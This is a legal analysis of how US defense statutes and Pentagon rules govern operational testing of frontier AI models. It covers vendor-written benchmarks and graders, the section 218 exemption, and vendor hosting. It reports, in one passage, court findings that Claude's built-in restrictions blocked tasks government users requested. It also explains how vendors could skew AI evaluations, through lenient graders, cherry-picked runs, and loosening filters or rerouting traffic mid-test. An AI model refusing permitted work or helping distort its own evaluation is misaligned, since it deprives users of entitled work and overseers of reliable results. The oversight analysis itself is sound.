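No court or official appears to have applied the criteria ban to an AI model, so the answers below are interpretations of the statute's text. The ban covers a vendor only if it took part in developing, producing or testing a system "for a military department" or another listed customer. In the brigade's case, the vendor trained its planning model for office workers and programmers, and the Army became a customer later.

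On a narrow reading, a vendor that trained a model for general use did not do that work "for" the Army. The text puts work "for a military department" beside work "for another contractor", so "for" seems to identify the company's customer at the time. The problem is that this reading would let the vendor help write the test for its own product, which a radar manufacturer could not do.

A broader reading considers the whole system that the brigade will use, not only the model. A vendor that trains the model further on Army documents or loosens a safeguard for military users is helping to develop that system for the Army, and the text sets no minimum amount of work. A vendor that runs trials for the Army before delivery has also taken part in "testing". This reading would cover most military versions of a commercial model, but it is weak where the Army buys exactly what the public buys. If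 running the model for the brigade counted as "producing" the system, the company that sold the brigade its laptops would arguably be a producer too.

Whether the ban applies can also depend on the customer. If an integrator pays the vendor to adapt the model, the vendor is working "for another contractor" and the ban applies. The ban also covers work for a military department or a Defense Agency, but section 111 of title 10 lists the Office of the Secretary of Defense separately from both. On a literal reading, then, the ban does not cover a vendor that adapts a model directly for the Secretary's office. Congress probably did not intend this gap, and the vendor has the same interest in the result whichever office signs the contract.

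The ban also leaves a gap in timing, because it covers a contractor that "has participated" or "is participating", but not one that is about to. The literal text would allow a vendor to suggest criteria in March and begin its first work for the Army in June, though the vendor would have to stay out of any later revision of the criteria.

### Benchmarks, graders and pass marks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a way of scoring the answers. An automated grader is software, often another AI model, that does the scoring. Suppose a vendor covered by the ban has a benchmark of 200 planning problems, a grader that accepts or rejects each plan, and a pass mark of 75%. The Army's test command wants to use all three in its field test, where the brigade's officers would use the model to work through the problems. The benchmark would determine what data the testers collect, the grader would determine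 how they assess performance, and the pass mark would determine what they conclude.

Treating a vendor as involved "(in any way)" whenever the command adopts something the vendor wrote is too broad, although the words support that strict reading. The vendor may have published the benchmark years earlier, with no military test in mind, and the command may have chosen it because other researchers trust it. Under the strict reading, a vendor could even prevent the command from using a revealing set of problems by publishing it first.

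On a lenient reading, the command "establishes" the criteria when it selects them, whoever wrote them. That interpretation would let a command with no AI specialists approve the vendor's entire scheme unread, in which case the ban would achieve nothing.

The more defensible position lies between the two and depends on what the vendor did for this test. If the command asks the vendor to write the planning problems, the vendor is plainly involved. If the command compares published benchmarks, picks one and drops any problems that do not resemble the brigade's work, the choice is the command's own. But the text does not make this distinction, and a vendor that wrote a benchmark with future Army customers in mind would be hard to classify.

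The grader requires more caution because its errors can change whether the model passes. Suppose experienced officers would accept 140 of the model's 200 plans (70%). The vendor's grader accepts 126 of those 140 (90%), but also 24 of the other 60 (40%). That makes 150 accepted plans, so the model scores exactly 75% and passes a test it would have failed if the officers had graded the plans.

A grader that checks whether a convoy's route crosses a bridge too weak for its vehicles can fairly be called an instrument, like a stopwatch, with the criteria contained in the instructions it follows. That argument is much less convincing for a grader that decides whether a plan is sound, because the standard of soundness comes partly from the grader itself. If the command writes its own instructions and has the vendor's general-purpose model apply them, the vendor's part is smaller, but its training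 of the model still affects which plans are graded as sound. Using a competitor's model would avoid the ban, since the competitor had no part in the system, though the competitor might gain from a bad result. Whichever grader the command uses, it can have officers mark a sample of the plans and look for errors like those in the example.

The vendor's pass mark is the hardest of the three to defend. It directly defines how good is good enough, and the command has no technical need for it, because the command can work out from the brigade's mission how many bad plans the staff could catch and correct in the time they have. A pass mark set this way does not involve the vendor, even if it is also 75%.

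Vendor criteria can also enter through test data. Under Pentagon policy, operational testers are to use contractors' results as much as they can. If they accept a score from the vendor's own benchmark, run during development, they also accept the vendor's choice of problems and its grader. They can regrade the model's original answers under their own criteria, but the vendor will still have chosen the problems.

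### Which outside evaluators may help

The test command might instead get help from a company that specialises in evaluating AI models. Suppose two such companies know the brigade's model well. The vendor paid one to look for dangerous abilities before releasing the model, while the other has tested the model only for the Army.

Subparagraph (B) exempts the company that worked only for the Army. If the vendor held a Pentagon contract, the company that the vendor paid tested the model "for another contractor". On a literal reading, that company may never help set the criteria, even if the job lasted a week and its findings about the model were harsh. Working for the Army afterwards would not lift the ban, because the company's testing would still not have been "solely" for the government.

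There are two arguments against that result. First, the evaluator may have tested an earlier model, or a public version without the Army's changes, which was arguably not the system now under test. This argument weakens as the two versions become more alike. Second, "another contractor" may mean a company that was acting as a Pentagon contractor when it ordered the work, not any company that held a Pentagon contract. A safety check before a public release would then fall outside the ban. But this reading relies on the same narrow sense of "for" that would free a vendor selling the Army an unmodified commercial model, and it is difficult to accept one conclusion without the other.

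The ban depends on whom a group tested the model for, not on whether it was paid. A research group that got free access from the vendor and published its findings on its own behalf arguably tested the model only for itself, so the ban would not apply. This would be true even if the group needed the vendor's goodwill to study the next model.

The exception for government testing also has a weakness, because it treats the government as a disinterested client. The client may have been the program office, which wants a good result early. The exception lets an evaluator help set the criteria even if it has depended on that office's contracts for ten years, while the ban still applies to an evaluator that took a single fee from the vendor and wrote a damning report.

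## Which AI purchases the rules reach

The employee ban clearly applied to the radar in the earlier examples because it was an expensive weapon that the Army bought in the usual way. AI purchases are more varied. The Air Force might order a combat aircraft with a model built into it, the Army might begin a program for software that helps its staff choose targets, and the Pentagon might pay for a chat service that everyone in the department can use. One vendor could supply the same model for all three, but the law would restrict its engineers differently in each case.

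### The conditions for the employee ban

Section 4171(d) keeps contractor employees only out of the test that subsection (a) requires, so the ban depends on which programs subsection (a) covers. Under the text in the U.S. Code, a "covered" program has to meet three conditions:

- It is a major defense acquisition program, because its cost exceeds a statutory threshold or because the Pentagon has designated it as major.
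- It involves buying a weapon system.
- The weapon system is a "major system", a category with a lower cost threshold of its own.

The rules don't cover the chat service at any price because it is not a weapon system. A cheap drone with an excellent model aboard is a weapon system, but the rules don't cover it either because its program costs too little.

Targeting software is harder to classify because section 4171 does not define a weapon system. An air-defence radar is part of a weapon system, even though it fires nothing, because the missiles depend on it. Software that sends coordinates straight to a launcher has much the same role. Software that lists possible targets for a staff officer, who may ignore the list, is more like a map. Section 139 gives some support to this distinction, since its definition of an operational test mentions weapons and equipment separately. For software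 between these two cases, a program office can argue for the classification it prefers.

Title 10 describes a major system as a combination of elements that together meet a mission need, and those elements can include software. The rules can apply even if a vendor designed its model for office workers. Until 2011, the definition in subsection (a) required a "conventional weapons system" that was "designed for use in combat". A program office might have tried to use those words to exclude a system built around a commercial model, but Congress has since removed them.

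The test director's power to approve test plans applies to a different set of programs. Subsection (b) uses the definition in section 139, which includes any program the director designates. The Department of Defense says a program can be designated for high cost, strong interest from Congress or the Pentagon, or a role in a critical combat mission. The director could therefore designate a low-cost but important AI program and would then have to approve its test plan in writing. The designation would not make it a covered program under subsection (a), so the employee ban still would not apply.

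### The definition that Congress left behind

The employee ban also contains a drafting error. Subsection (d) applies to a major defense acquisition program "as defined in subsection (a)(2)". That reference was correct until January 2011, when Congress rewrote subsection (a) without updating subsection (d). Paragraph (a)(2) now defines only a "covered major defense acquisition program" and a "covered designated major subprogram".

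Read literally, the ban has applied to no program since 2011, because the definition it relies on no longer exists. A court would be very unlikely to accept that reading, since it would mean that Congress had repealed the ban by accident while leaving its text in place. Congress also amended paragraph (a)(2) in 2021 to correct other cross-references, and it kept subsection (d) when it renumbered the section.

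One sensible way to repair the reference is to read it as meaning a covered program. The other is to ignore the words in brackets and give "major defense acquisition program" its ordinary meaning in title 10. The choice rarely matters, because the ban applies only to tests that subsection (a) requires. For example, a very expensive supply system might be a major program in the ordinary sense, but subsection (a) does not require a test of it, so the ban does not apply under either reading.

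Missile defence is an exception. In 2017 Congress added elements of the ballistic missile defense system to the list of what must undergo an initial operational test, but only in subsection (a). The Pentagon buys these elements outside its standard purchasing system. If an element is not also a major defense acquisition program, the statute requires the test but does not ban the contractor's employees from taking part. A vendor's engineers could then help run a model that assigns interceptors to incoming missiles during the test. Congress probably overlooked this, since impartial testing is no less important for missile defence.

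The 2011 amendment also narrowed the ban in a way that looks more deliberate. The old definition covered conventional weapon systems for combat if they were major systems. Now the program must also be a major defense acquisition program, which usually means a much higher cost. As a result, the test requirement and the ban no longer apply to some mid-sized weapon programs, and they are unlikely to apply to AI weapons that cost little to build.

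### Software programs and other transactions

The software acquisition pathway is a purchasing route for software that the Pentagon expects to keep changing. A program using it must deliver its first usable version within a year of committing funds, then add new capabilities at least once a year. Albon (2025) reported in *Hegseth mandates streamlined software acquisition approach in new memo* that the Secretary of Defense had directed the department's components to use the pathway. Much of the military's new AI software is therefore likely to be bought this way.

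Congress created the pathway in section 800 of Public Law 116-92, the defense act of December 2019, and has since moved it into section 3603 of title 10. Under the 2019 act, software bought this way did not count as a major defense acquisition program unless a senior acquisition official specifically directed otherwise, so a program on the pathway normally does not meet the first condition for a covered program, whatever its cost. The employee ban would have applied to very few software programs even before Congress exempted new ones from the test.

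An other transaction agreement is a form of agreement that the Pentagon can use in place of a standard procurement contract, often to pay for a prototype, and it frees both sides from many of the usual rules. Coverage under Section 4171 depends on how much a program costs and what it buys, regardless of the form of agreement, so a combat aircraft would remain a covered program even if the Air Force paid for it through other transactions.

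A company with such an agreement might argue that it is not a "contractor", the word both bans use. The argument has some basis, because Congress often treats contracts and other transactions as separate. But in ordinary English a contractor is anyone who does work for another under an agreement, and the company has the same interest in the test result under either kind of agreement.

The more practical gap is timing, because an initial operational test is due only when a program is about to go beyond low-rate production. A prototype has not reached that point, so the company's engineers can take part in its trials for years without the ban applying. The Pentagon eventually has to decide whether to build hardware in quantity, but a unit can keep using prototype software, so the decision that triggers the test may never come.

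### The exemption in section 218

On 18 December 2025, Congress removed the test requirement itself for some programs. Section 218 of Public Law 119-60, which PolicyRisk prints as a note to section 4171, orders the Secretary of Defense to establish an alternative testing route, the section 218 pathway. It covers two groups of programs:

- any defense acquisition program that the Secretary designates for the pathway, once the Pentagon has issued guidance on how it works;
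- any defense acquisition program "relating to software and covered hardware" that began on or after 18 December 2025.

The Secretary has broad power to designate programs. Section 218 does not limit it to software, inexpensive programs or programs that began after the act, so the Secretary could designate a bomber. The employee ban has no waiver procedure, but designating a program would have much the same effect as a waiver, because it would remove the test the ban applies to.

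The description of the second group is awkward, but it most likely means programs of the kind that the software pathway serves, whether they buy software alone or software with some hardware. A combat aircraft would then fall outside the group. Section 218 does not define "covered hardware", but section 220 of the same act takes its definition from section 3603 and directs officials to buy such hardware, along with software, through the software pathway. Two other readings make less sense. A program "relating to software" could be almost any modern weapon program, since aircraft and missiles are full of software. The word "and" might also suggest that a program has to include covered hardware, which would leave out programs that buy software alone.

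Section 218 exempts covered programs from any requirement "in law, regulation, or policy" to hold an operational test tied to a particular milestone, and gives the initial operational test as its example. It also exempts them from writing a test and evaluation master plan, which normally sets out all of a program's testing, if they carry out two shorter strategies instead. The Secretary may drop other testing documents and approval steps that do not suit a fast-moving program.

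The exemption seems to have taken effect at once for new software programs, though this is open to argument. Section 218 provides that each covered program "shall be exempt". That is stronger than the account in War on the Rocks, a national security publication, which described certain software programs as having access to the alternative route without a guarantee of it. The section also covers new software programs from the date of the act, but makes the Secretary's designations wait for the guidance. Congress would have had little reason to use two dates if both groups had to wait. However, the section lists the exemption among the features that the new pathway must have, so one could argue that there is no exemption until the Secretary has set the pathway up.

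### What replaces the test

Section 218 calls for testing and data collection throughout a program's life, in place of one large test near the end of development. The military department buying the system, acting through its own testers, must write a single strategy that gives developmental and operational testing the same objectives. The details may change as results come in. The department must also write a data strategy that covers what raw data it will collect, what criteria it will use to evaluate the system, and how it will store and analyse the results. The data can come from prototypes, systems already in use and digital twins, which are computer copies of real systems.

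The data strategy must also cover results the contractor submits from its own development and testing, including a process for validating them independently "if needed". Section 218 does not specify who decides whether validation is needed, or on what grounds. The department writes the strategy, so in practice it will usually decide. Its program office wants the system soon, and its testers may have little time.

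Checking a vendor's grading may take only a few days. Suppose a vendor submits records of 2,000 trial runs of targeting software and reports that 1,900 of the answers (95%) were correct. Army testers draw 100 runs at random, compare the answers with the original images, and find that only 80 were correct. If the vendor's figure were right, the testers would expect about 95 correct answers, and chance would almost never produce a result as low as 80. They would therefore have good reason to distrust the vendor's grading.

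But that check would not reveal how the vendor chose the runs. If the vendor had made 5,000 runs and submitted the 2,000 easiest, the Army could regrade all 2,000, agree with every grade, and still overestimate the software. The testers would need a record of all 5,000 runs, or trials of their own on problems the vendor had never seen.

Section 218 may help with the missing runs, because it requires the federal government to own "all raw test data and associated analytics". It is unclear how much that includes for a commercial model. The Army would say it includes every test that bears on the software it is buying. The vendor would say that tests it ran for the general market, before the Army was a customer, are not part of the program. The vendor's reading seems more natural for those early tests, since the duty applies to each covered program and its life cycle, but it is much weaker for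 tests of the Army's own version. A careful program office would settle the point in the contract, before the vendor had any results to withhold.

### What the test director may demand

The test director has a role only in covered programs that the director's office has chosen to oversee. For those, section 218 gives the director more data than usual and much less control:

| Matter | Major program under section 4171 | Covered program under section 218 |
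|---|---|---|
| Test plan | The director must approve it in writing before testing starts | The director may not require a specific plan or approve testing in advance |
| Method and documents | The director can make approval depend on them | The director may not require a particular method or format |
| Data | The director may see the department's records | The director has unrestricted access to the raw data and analytics that the military departments maintain |
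| Report | A separate report before the final decision on full production | A summary in the director's annual report |

The director can still evaluate the data independently, judge whether the strategy is good enough and identify its deficiencies. Section 218 also requires the director to consider whether the program is learning from its tests fast enough. If the Army decided not to validate the vendor's 2,000 runs, the director could report that to Congress as a deficiency but could not stop the Army from relying on those runs.

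The director's right of access covers data that the military departments maintain, so it does not clearly extend to logs on a vendor's servers. The department is supposed to put all raw test data in repositories that the director can use, but it can do that only if it gets the data from the vendor. Continuous oversight also requires analysts, and Scanlon (2026), in *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, reported a watchdog's finding that staff cuts had let weapons reach troops with undocumented shortfalls.

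The separate report that section 4171(b) requires on a major program may have survived, because the exemption covers test events and a report is not one. The Secretary might try to drop it as testing documentation that does not suit the pathway, but that would be a bold reading, since the report is meant to inform Congress and section 218 calls for maintaining independent oversight. For programs outside section 4171(b), only the annual summary remains, and the public may not see it if the Pentagon ends public versions of the office's findings, as Terrill reported.

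### What is left of the two bans

Section 218 does not mention contractor employees, but the ban on them in subsection (d) does not apply to a covered program. The ban applies only to the test that subsection (a) requires, and a covered program does not have to undergo that test. The Army could still choose to put the targeting software through a full field test with ordinary soldiers. Because that test would be voluntary, the statute would let the vendor's engineers take part, even those with no planned role in combat.

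Congress may not have intended this. The exemption deals with the timing and paperwork of testing, and contractor employees can distort a series of small tests as easily as one large test. But Congress also wanted industry and the services to share data from the start of a program, and a strict ban would be hard to apply to testing that mixes the contractor's work with the government's. Either way, the ban's text is so specific that a court could not easily apply it to other tests.

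The criteria ban is more likely to apply, because its wording does not seem to limit it to the initial operational test. Subsection (f), on who pays for testing, supports that reading, because both it and subsection (d) contain the limiting words "required under subsection (a)", which the criteria ban lacks. A covered program still has operational testing in the general sense of section 139, because section 218 directs the services to combine it with developmental testing, not to abolish it. None of the exemptions removes the criteria ban, because it is not a test event, a document or an approval process.

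The main counterargument is that the word "the" in the criteria ban may refer to the test in subsection (a). A contractor could add that Congress asked for one set of objectives for all testing, and that contractors normally help set objectives during development. But the Army can ask a vendor what the software is supposed to do without letting the vendor decide how many wrong targets are acceptable in combat. The argument that the ban survives is stronger. If it does, the vendor may not help write the evaluation criteria that section 218 requires in every data strategy.

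The criteria ban would still be easy to evade. The director can no longer insist on approving a plan that might reveal where the criteria came from. And if a service relied entirely on laboratory data and digital twins, it would hold no field test, and therefore no operational test as section 139 defines it, so the ban would not apply.

### The missing guidance and the 2027 act

Section 218 required the Secretary to issue guidance within 180 days, by 16 June 2026. As of early December, no guidance appears to be public. This is only weak evidence that none exists, because the Pentagon could have issued it as an internal memorandum. The timing matters particularly for weapons, because the Secretary cannot designate any program for the pathway until the guidance is issued. The Secretary's report to Congress on how the pathway is working is not due until December 2028.

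Section 211 of the Senate's pending defense bill for fiscal year 2027 would replace the words "relating to software and covered hardware" so that the second group consists of programs on the software acquisition pathway under section 3603. This would settle the argument about the word "and" and make clear that an aircraft does not qualify merely because it contains software. Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) reproduces the text as the committee reported it on 15 June.

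The amendment would also take the exemption away from some programs. It would keep the starting date of 18 December 2025, so a software program that began outside the software pathway in January 2026 would be exempt today but lose the exemption when the amendment passed. Its program office would then have to move it onto the pathway, persuade the Secretary to designate it, or follow the ordinary testing rules.

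Whether the change will become law is uncertain. The House committee approved its own version in early June, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). The House bill's contents list, also on Bill Sponsor, has a section on the test director's deputies, but no neighbouring section obviously corresponds to the Senate's section 211. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce sent its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) to the leaders of both committees in October. *Defense, 2027*, a spending bill summary from Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans, cites the defense act by its Senate bill number, which suggests that the act was not yet law at the time. No final act appears to be public as of early December, so section 218 probably still stands as it did in December 2025.

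### The Pentagon's own rules

The statute leaves out so many AI purchases that the Department of Defense's instruction of December 2024 (DoD Instruction 5000.98) is important despite ranking below it. The instruction covers systems and services that the Pentagon buys through any of its standard purchasing routes, and some that it buys in other ways, such as missile defence. On all of these routes, it lets contractor employees take part in operational testing only to the extent that they are planned to take part in real missions.

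The amount of operational testing depends on the acquisition route. Business systems go through an operational assessment before a limited launch and an initial operational test before a full launch. Rapid prototypes go through operational demonstrations. When a system is bought to meet an urgent need, testers evaluate what they can before deployment and assess the system again afterwards. Services need operational testing only if they will affect troops' ability to fight effectively.

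The instruction is not quite consistent about the software pathway. One paragraph requires an initial operational test and forbids testers from substituting an operational assessment. Another lets them choose either one to support a release, depending on how critical the release is to the mission. The two paragraphs are compatible if an assessment is enough for a minor early release but the full test must happen before the software is fully in service.

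For new software programs, section 218 overrides the instruction's requirement for an initial operational test, because the exemption also covers requirements set by policy. It does not override the rule on contractor employees, because that rule limits who takes part in a test rather than requiring one. That rule is probably all that now keeps a vendor's engineers out of operational testing of new military software, and the Pentagon can change it without asking Congress.

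The instruction also refers testers of AI-enabled systems to a separate manual, but gives the wrong number for it. That manual, the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), took effect the same day and contains much that testers of a frontier model would want. It calls for an independent set of test data that the developer never sees. It also tells testers to record how the model changes between versions and to seek contract terms that give them access to the training data and the model, including its weights.

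But the manual does not apply to generative AI, which produces text or images, or to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. It concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers, such as photographs marked "tank" or "truck". The Department of Defense intends to extend the manual to the other kinds when test procedures for them have matured. Frontier models generate text, and many vendors train them with reinforcement learning, so both exclusions apply. Excluding generative AI seems inconsistent with the manual's instruction to plan for "hallucinations", a typical failure of generative AI.

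The exclusion removes the detailed procedures but not the general instruction, which contains no exception for generative AI. A vendor therefore cannot use the exclusion to get its employees into a test. Testers can still ask the vendor for the weights or for a secret set of test problems, but they have no ready-made list of what to demand and no manual to cite.

Either document may change soon. The Office of the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering's *DT&E of Software Guidebook*, a web page for developmental testers, invites software programs to join a survey that will inform future testing policy. The guidance that section 218 requires could also prompt a revision. The Pentagon can also grant waivers without publishing them, so a program office would need to confirm that the 2024 rules still bind it.

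### Three purchases

Under the statute and the 2024 policy documents, the three purchases from the start of the section come out as follows:

| Rule | Combat aircraft with a built-in model | Targeting software begun in 2026 | Department-wide chat service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial operational test under section 4171 | Yes, unless the Secretary designates the program | No | No |
| Employee ban | Yes, with the same proviso | No | No |
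| Criteria ban | Yes | Probably | Probably not |
| Pentagon rule on contractor employees | Yes | Yes, in any operational test | Only if someone holds an operational test |

The rules most clearly reach the aircraft, because its program costs enough to qualify, it is a weapon system, and the Air Force has to complete the initial operational test before full production. The ban applies to the manufacturer's employees but, for the reasons given earlier, may not apply to the staff of a vendor that only supplies the manufacturer.

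The Air Force might instead buy the aircraft's model through a separate software program that began in 2026. That program would be exempt, but the aircraft would not, and the Department of Defense requires the aircraft's test to include all the connected systems the aircraft needs for its mission. The employee ban would therefore still apply to a test that included the model.

Even so, splitting the purchase could weaken the aircraft's test. The Air Force would first try out the software separately, and no statute would keep the vendor's engineers out of those trials. Operational testers reuse earlier data where they can, so if the model appeared to give pilots good advice in the software trials, the testers might spend little time on it during the aircraft's test. The vendor's engineers would then have influenced the final evaluation without breaking the ban. The Pentagon's rule on contractor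 employees would prevent this only if the Air Force classed the software trials as operational testing.

The rules that apply to the targeting software depend on when the Army began the program. If it began in January 2026 on the software pathway, the program is exempt from the initial operational test, and only the Pentagon's rule binds the vendor's engineers. If it had begun in November 2025, section 218 would not cover it until the Secretary designated it. The statutory ban would probably still not apply, because a program on the software pathway does not normally count as a major program. But the instruction would require an initial operational test, and the director would have to approve the test plan if the program was on the oversight list. For software like this, section 218 mainly removed a test that Pentagon policy required, along with the director's control over that test.

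Section 218 does not define when a program begins. The start of a new program is obvious, but the Army could also add a frontier model to targeting software it has used since 2022. That is probably a change to an existing program, so the exemption would not apply. An office that wanted the exemption might give the upgrade its own name and budget and call it a new program. That argument would be less convincing the more the upgrade shared with the old software.

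Subsection (a) does not cover the chat service because it is not a weapon system. If its users only draft letters and summarise documents, a trial of it is not an operational test under section 139, because the trial does not test whether the service is fit for combat. The criteria ban would then not apply, and the vendor could help write the trial's scoring rules. The Pentagon would probably buy the service by subscription, and its instruction would not require operational testing of a purchase that made no difference in combat.

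That conclusion holds only while people use the service for office work. A staff officer with the chat service on a laptop can ask it to compare routes for an attack without any new purchase. If the Army had bought the same model as part of targeting software, the model would at least have gone through operational testing under the Pentagon's rule. The instruction provides for follow-on tests when a system takes on a new mission, but someone first has to notice the change, and with a general-purpose model the change may be only a different question from the user.

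## When the vendor hosts the model under test

A manufacturer can deliver a radar and leave, but a vendor that hosts a model has to keep it running whenever officers use it. If the brigade's planning model runs on the vendor's servers, the brigade cannot hold its test without the vendor's staff. The employee ban and the Pentagon's own rule let those staff do only the work that the Pentagon plans for them to do once the brigade relies on the model.

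### Three hosting arrangements

If the model runs in the vendor's data centre, the vendor's staff can read every question the officers type, unless the vendor has limited their access. They can also change the filters, the standing instructions or the model itself without touching the brigade's laptops. The vendor's engineers have to be on duty, because nobody else can restart a failed server.

Another company can instead host the model in a cloud for government customers. The vendor supplies a copy of the weights, and the cloud company's staff run the servers. After that, the vendor may have no access, or it may still operate the filters around the model.

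The Army could also hold the model's weights on its own hardware, such as servers in the headquarters' trucks. Soldiers or Army civilians would run the model, and the vendor could not read the questions or change the service unless the Army gave it access. The Army would need enough chips and people who could keep a large model running in the field. If the vendor sent a technician to help them, that person would be in the same position as the radar's field representative.

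| Where the model runs | Who can read the test inputs | Who can change the service | Whose staff must be on duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's own servers | The vendor | The vendor | The vendor's |
| Government cloud run by another company | Possibly the cloud company; the vendor only if the terms allow it | The cloud company and the government; also the vendor if it runs the filters | The cloud company's; also the vendor's if it runs the filters |
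| Military hardware | The military | The military | The military's |

Even without access to the model, the vendor still has some influence over its behavior through training. If the vendor trained the model to refuse certain requests, it will still refuse them when running on a computer in an Army truck.

### The terms that vendors have published

The fullest public account of a cloud arrangement comes from a lawsuit. After Anthropic refused to drop two limits on the use of its model Claude, the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk in early 2026, and Anthropic sued. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon had been using Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, since March 2025. Anthropic supplied it through partner companies' platforms. Once Anthropic had provided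 the model to the Pentagon or a main defence contractor, it had no further part in deployment and could not view prompts, alter the model or shut it down. Monitoring software gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the software could not block anything.

Cloud companies and the Pentagon tested each new Claude model before approving it for operations. Anthropic did not run or supervise the tests, though it responded to the Pentagon's feedback and requests.

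Much of this comes from Anthropic's own evidence, and the company had good reason to play down its control. But the Pentagon had an equally strong reason to dispute that evidence, because it had argued that Anthropic might disable Claude during a war. The Pentagon did not rebut it, and the district court treated the facts as undisputed.

The arrangement did not stop Claude from refusing requests. In September 2026 an appeals court upheld a separate order excluding Anthropic, issued under a different statute. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the judges noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once prevented tasks government users had asked for. One incident described by the district court is weak evidence about Claude Gov, because it involved a civilian health agency using the ordinary commercial model. The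 appeals court's ruling left in place a bar on the use of Claude by the military and its contractors, so Claude Gov is more useful as a precedent than as something the brigade could buy.

OpenAI has kept much more control over its service. Its *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a cloud-only deployment for classified work, in which the company has "full discretion" over its safety stack, the set of protections around the model. OpenAI runs and updates the classifiers, programs that sort material into permitted and forbidden kinds. It does not supply models without safeguards, nor does it install any models on edge devices, which are computers in the field, such as those aboard a drone. Its security-cleared engineers help the government use the models, and its safety researchers are "in the loop".

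The staffing terms matter most for the employee ban, and they are vague. OpenAI calls its engineers "forward-deployed", which in the software industry means that they work closely with a customer, often at the customer's site, not that they are near a battlefield. The company does not say how many there are or whether they would stay in a war. In a statement that presents the deal as safer than Anthropic's, OpenAI quotes the contract on lawful uses but describes the hosting and staffing in its own words. It also does not say whose servers it uses. Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department to deploy its AI* noted at the time that OpenAI was not yet on the Amazon cloud that the government uses.

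Google and xAI are harder to place. In spring 2026 the War Department announced agreements with eight companies, including Google, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. The companies will put their AI on networks for secret data and for the most highly classified data, which Breaking Defense (2026) identifies as Impact Levels 6 and 7. The announcement commits them to "provide resources" for this but doesn't specify who will host the models, who will control the safeguards or whether the companies will send engineers. Three of the eight, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle (2026), run clouds. Google both develops models and runs a cloud, so for a Google model the first two rows of the table could describe the same company.

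Since January 2026 the Pentagon has also required its AI contracts to permit "any lawful use", but that requirement does not determine who runs the model. OpenAI, for example, accepted a clause allowing all lawful purposes and still kept its safety stack.

### What the combat-role exception allows

Suppose the Army plans for the vendor to host the brigade's model in combat. The vendor's engineers would then have a planned combat role even if they worked in a data centre far from the fighting, like the technician who repairs the radar's circuit boards at the factory. They may also host the model in the test, but only "to the extent" that the Army plans for them to do so in combat. Suppose also that the wartime contract provides two engineers on each shift, a response to faults within an hour, and servers shared with three other brigades.

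The vendor could not then put ten engineers on each shift for the test. It also could not seat one beside the staff officers to improve their prompts, unless the Army planned to have one there in combat. The temptation to overstaff a test is stronger on classified networks, because only staff with clearances can work on them. A vendor with 20 cleared engineers for all its military customers could assign all of them to a two-week test, but it could not give every brigade that many in a war.

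Reserving server capacity for the test would also distort the result. Suppose four brigades share servers that can answer 100 requests a minute, and each brigade sends 30. In a war, they would send 120 a minute in total, and the queue would grow by 20 every minute. After half an hour, 600 requests would be waiting, and an officer with a new question would wait six minutes for the servers to reach it. If the brigade being tested had the servers to itself, its officers would never queue. The load on a shared service can be large. The War Department says that more than 1.3 million people used GenAI.mil, its unclassified AI platform, in its first five months.

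The employee ban covers people, so extra servers alone do not violate it. But an engineer who sets them aside for the test would violate it, because the plan includes no such work. The extra servers are also open to objection under the Pentagon's instruction on operational testing, which requires the test to use the hardware and software intended for deployment.

Live fixes need more care, because some of them belong in the test. If a server crashes and an engineer restarts it within the hour, the brigade gets the service it would have in combat. But suppose a filter blocks a question about where to place artillery, and the wartime contract sends such complaints to a weekly review. An engineer who loosened the filter in ten minutes would be going beyond the plan. The testers should count the blocked answers until the review would have dealt with them. (Whether the test is still valid after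 the vendor changes the model is a separate problem.)

The vendor might also watch the brigade's traffic more closely than it would in service. Normally, an alarm might alert the shift when 5% of requests fail. In the test, an engineer could notice the first failure and move the brigade's traffic to a healthy server before any officer complained. Watching alone may not count as involvement, just as a silent observer at a radar test is not involved in it. Moving the traffic does count, and it is lawful only if the plan provides for that kind of attention.

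The Army cannot see any of this from the brigade's headquarters, but it can write the vendor's staffing, capacity and response times into the test plan. Once a test has begun, the Department of Defense requires testers to consult the head of the operational test agency before departing from approved parts of the plan. If the program is on the oversight list, the test director must also agree. Under such a plan, adding a shift of engineers would need consent. The Army would still need shift records and server logs, or an observer in the vendor's control room, to find out whether the vendor had added one.

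For most new military software, only the Pentagon's rule applies. Under that rule, a vendor that will host the model for peacetime operations may host it in a test, even if the Army would move the model to its own machines during a war.

### A host that might leave

Hosting also makes the test result depend on the vendor remaining involved. OpenAI says it could end its contract if the government broke the terms. In Anthropic's case, the government ended the relationship. In an April 2026 order reproduced in Reason (2026), the appeals court observed that this was happening during a significant military conflict and that the Pentagon relied on the company for regular updates.

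The Pentagon had given itself up to six months to replace Claude. Anthropic could not shut down the models already in place, so the military could keep them running in the meantime without the company's cooperation. A brigade whose model ran on the vendor's servers would need that cooperation every day. Its testers could cut the connection for part of the exercise and measure how well the staff planned without the model, which would also show what happens when an enemy jams the link.

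### Whether keeping servers running is "conduct"

A vendor might argue that it does not need the exception because its engineers are not involved in the conduct of the test. The testers choose the scenario, the officers use the model and government staff record the results. On this view, the engineers only keep a service running, as the power company that supplies the base does, and some of them may not know that a test is under way.

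The comparison with the power company fails because only the vendor is the system's contractor. Keeping a server running is operation or maintenance, so it counts as conduct of the test for the same reason that repairing the radar does.

Testers must also judge the hosting. Under the instruction, the software in an initial operational test includes its helpdesk, upgrades and continuity of operations (keeping the service available when something goes wrong). A three-hour outage during the test is a finding about the model's suitability, so anyone who shortens it to one hour affects that finding.

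The vendor's argument is stronger for staff whose work has no connection with the brigade. A technician who replaces a cooling fan in a data hall that serves thousands of customers would have done so that day even without the test. A sensible reading of the statute would not cover that technician, or the factory worker who made the radar's spare parts.

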